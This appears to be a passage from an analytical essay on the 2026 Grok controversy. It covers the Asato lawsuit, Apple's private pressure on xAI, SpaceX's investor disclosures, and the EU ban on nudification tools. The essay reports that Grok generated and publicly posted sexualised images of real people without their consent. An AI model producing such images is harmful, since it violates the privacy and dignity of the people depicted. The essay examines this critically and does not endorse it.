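The Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI in London in June 2026 for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. After she criticised Musk and Grok in public, users had prompted Grok to make images of her, including a video that she says showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. In July she asked the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). xAI denies liability.

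Ireland's communications minister said in January that responsibility lay with the users who made the images, and they certainly deserve much of it. Hartford made the same argument for uncensored models. It fits Grok on X badly, because xAI's machines generated the images and Grok's own account published them, whereas a hobbyist's model runs on the user's computer.

### What Apple did in private

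On 9 January, three American senators asked Apple and Google to enforce their rules against X and Grok. Apple didn't remove either app, but it privately demanded changes. This became known months later, when NBC News obtained a letter that Apple had sent to the senators on 30 January. According to the letter, Apple found that both apps violated its guidelines and demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected a first update because the changes didn't go far enough. It then accepted a revised version of X but rejected the revised Grok, and warned that it might remove Grok from the App Store. It approved a later version of Grok, as The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* recounts.

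The threat probably influenced xAI a lot. Apple could have removed Grok from the App Store in a day, without a hearing or an appeal court, and Grok would have been cut off from new iPhone users. The Next Web suggests that Apple's demands help explain why the restrictions xAI announced that month were so inconsistent.

Apple was much less strict with little-known companies. The Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cites an investigation that found Apple and Google had hosted dozens of apps for undressing people in photos. Apple's rule against offensive content applied equally to these apps and to Grok, but Apple seems to have enforced it against Grok because senators and reporters were watching, so this pressure depends heavily on how prominent a product is.

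Payment companies could have acted too, since X was charging for the feature after 8 January, but none is known to have done so.

### Did permissiveness cost xAI any business?

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. In its prospectus, which Reuters reviewed, SpaceX warned investors that the investigations could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* quotes a passage on Spicy mode that mentions "user or advertiser backlash" and limits on selling through certain partners. American law requires such warnings, and they also protect a company against lawsuits, so they don't show that SpaceX expected these things to happen.

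SpaceX has also set aside more than $500 million for potential litigation losses, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), though some of that may be for unrelated cases. That amount would ruin most start-ups. But SpaceX raised $75 billion from its share sale on 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), so the reserve is less than 1% of the proceeds. Investors were also buying into rockets and satellites, and might have judged xAI differently on its own.

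Evidence of customers leaving is harder to find. SpaceX says in its amended filing, the *S-1/A*, that it has a limited number of customers for its AI products compared with some competitors. It also says that downloads of the Grok app have sometimes fallen, which it attributes to rivals' new models, its own update cycles and changing habits. xAI was also younger than its main competitors, which would explain the limited number of customers even if Grok had been as cautious as Claude.

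Advertisers can punish X more easily, because most have no long-term commitment and can stop spending at any time. SpaceX acknowledges this in the filing and says offensive content could also drive users away. But it presents both as risks, and doesn't report that advertisers left over the images.

Government buyers don't appear to have punished the company either. Federal agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, so the government could have pressured the company. It instead pressured Anthropic, which had fewer scandals and more restrictions. Business software companies such as Microsoft were also offering Grok by the summer.

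Grok is not known to have lost any contract because it was permissive. Some buyers may have ruled it out without saying so publicly. Others may have thought that the bikini images from Grok's public account had little to do with its use as a coding tool.

### Denial, exception or fault?

xAI did not claim a right to undress people. It told NBC News that it "strictly prohibits" users from making explicit deepfakes without consent or using its tools to undress real people, and X said that it had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity. By the test of justification from the Nicaragua case, this confirms the rule. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI had blamed a faulty update. This time it put more of the blame on users for breaking its terms.

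The company followed the rule less closely than its statements suggested. It professed zero tolerance, yet its first response was to charge for the feature. Musk had also reportedly reacted to the trend with laughing emojis, according to the senators' letter (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Luján urge Apple and Google to remove X*).

A developer that blocks an image only where it is illegal is obeying the law, since it would refuse to make the image anywhere if it thought the image was wrong. xAI seems to have acted for both reasons, because its rule for Grok's X account covers every country but it made other restrictions depend on local law.

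Musk continued to reject the mainstream norm on sexual content in general. In March 2026, with the investigations under way, he said that anything allowed in an R-rated film was allowed in Grok's image generator. Sam Altman had made the same comparison for ChatGPT's adult mode. That standard is for fiction and leaves the rule about real people unchanged.

### The same laws without the convention

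Grok's pictures would still have been illegal in many places if the laws were the same but OpenAI and Anthropic had never trained a model to refuse anything. The laws that applied don't depend on how an AI assistant ought to behave. Malaysia's regulator relied on a communications law from 1998, and India's on an act from 2000 with rules from 2021. The European Union's privacy law has applied since 2018. The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 in response to intimate images shared without consent, whatever software made them.

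The complaints also suggest that people's objections didn't depend on how other chatbots behaved. One woman who found a sexualised picture of herself wrote that she hadn't given Grok her permission. She would have had the same grievance, and perhaps a stronger one, if every chatbot did this.

Apple's guidelines are hard to attribute to AI developers' convention, because the influence may have run the other way. Anthropic took some of Claude's original principles from Apple's terms of service. Some of what looks like a convention among AI developers was already common among companies that run platforms.

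The convention may still have affected how people judged xAI. Other chatbots' refusals made Grok stand out and showed that a company can sell a popular image generator without letting it digitally undress strangers. Vergnolle cites a legal complaint that accuses xAI of failing to use "industry-standard guardrails", an accusation that depends on the industry already having a standard.

This matters more now because the EU added a ban on nudification tools to the AI Act after the affair. The Parliament's first version, described in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have exempted any system with effective measures to prevent such images. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the agreed version covers systems built to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also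 covers systems sold "without reasonable safety measures" against such material, so a general chatbot can be illegal if it lacks those measures.

The obvious way for courts and regulators to decide which measures are reasonable is to look at what other developers already do. If they do that, a habit that companies adopted voluntarily will become a legal minimum, and a newcomer will be unable to drop it even if customers don't mind. None of Tillman's four mechanisms quite describes this kind of lock-in. It would be narrow, because the ban doesn't cover erotica with imaginary adults, rude jokes or politics. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the answer when regulators haven't finished enforcing the old ones. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so the courts have had no time to decide what "reasonable" means.
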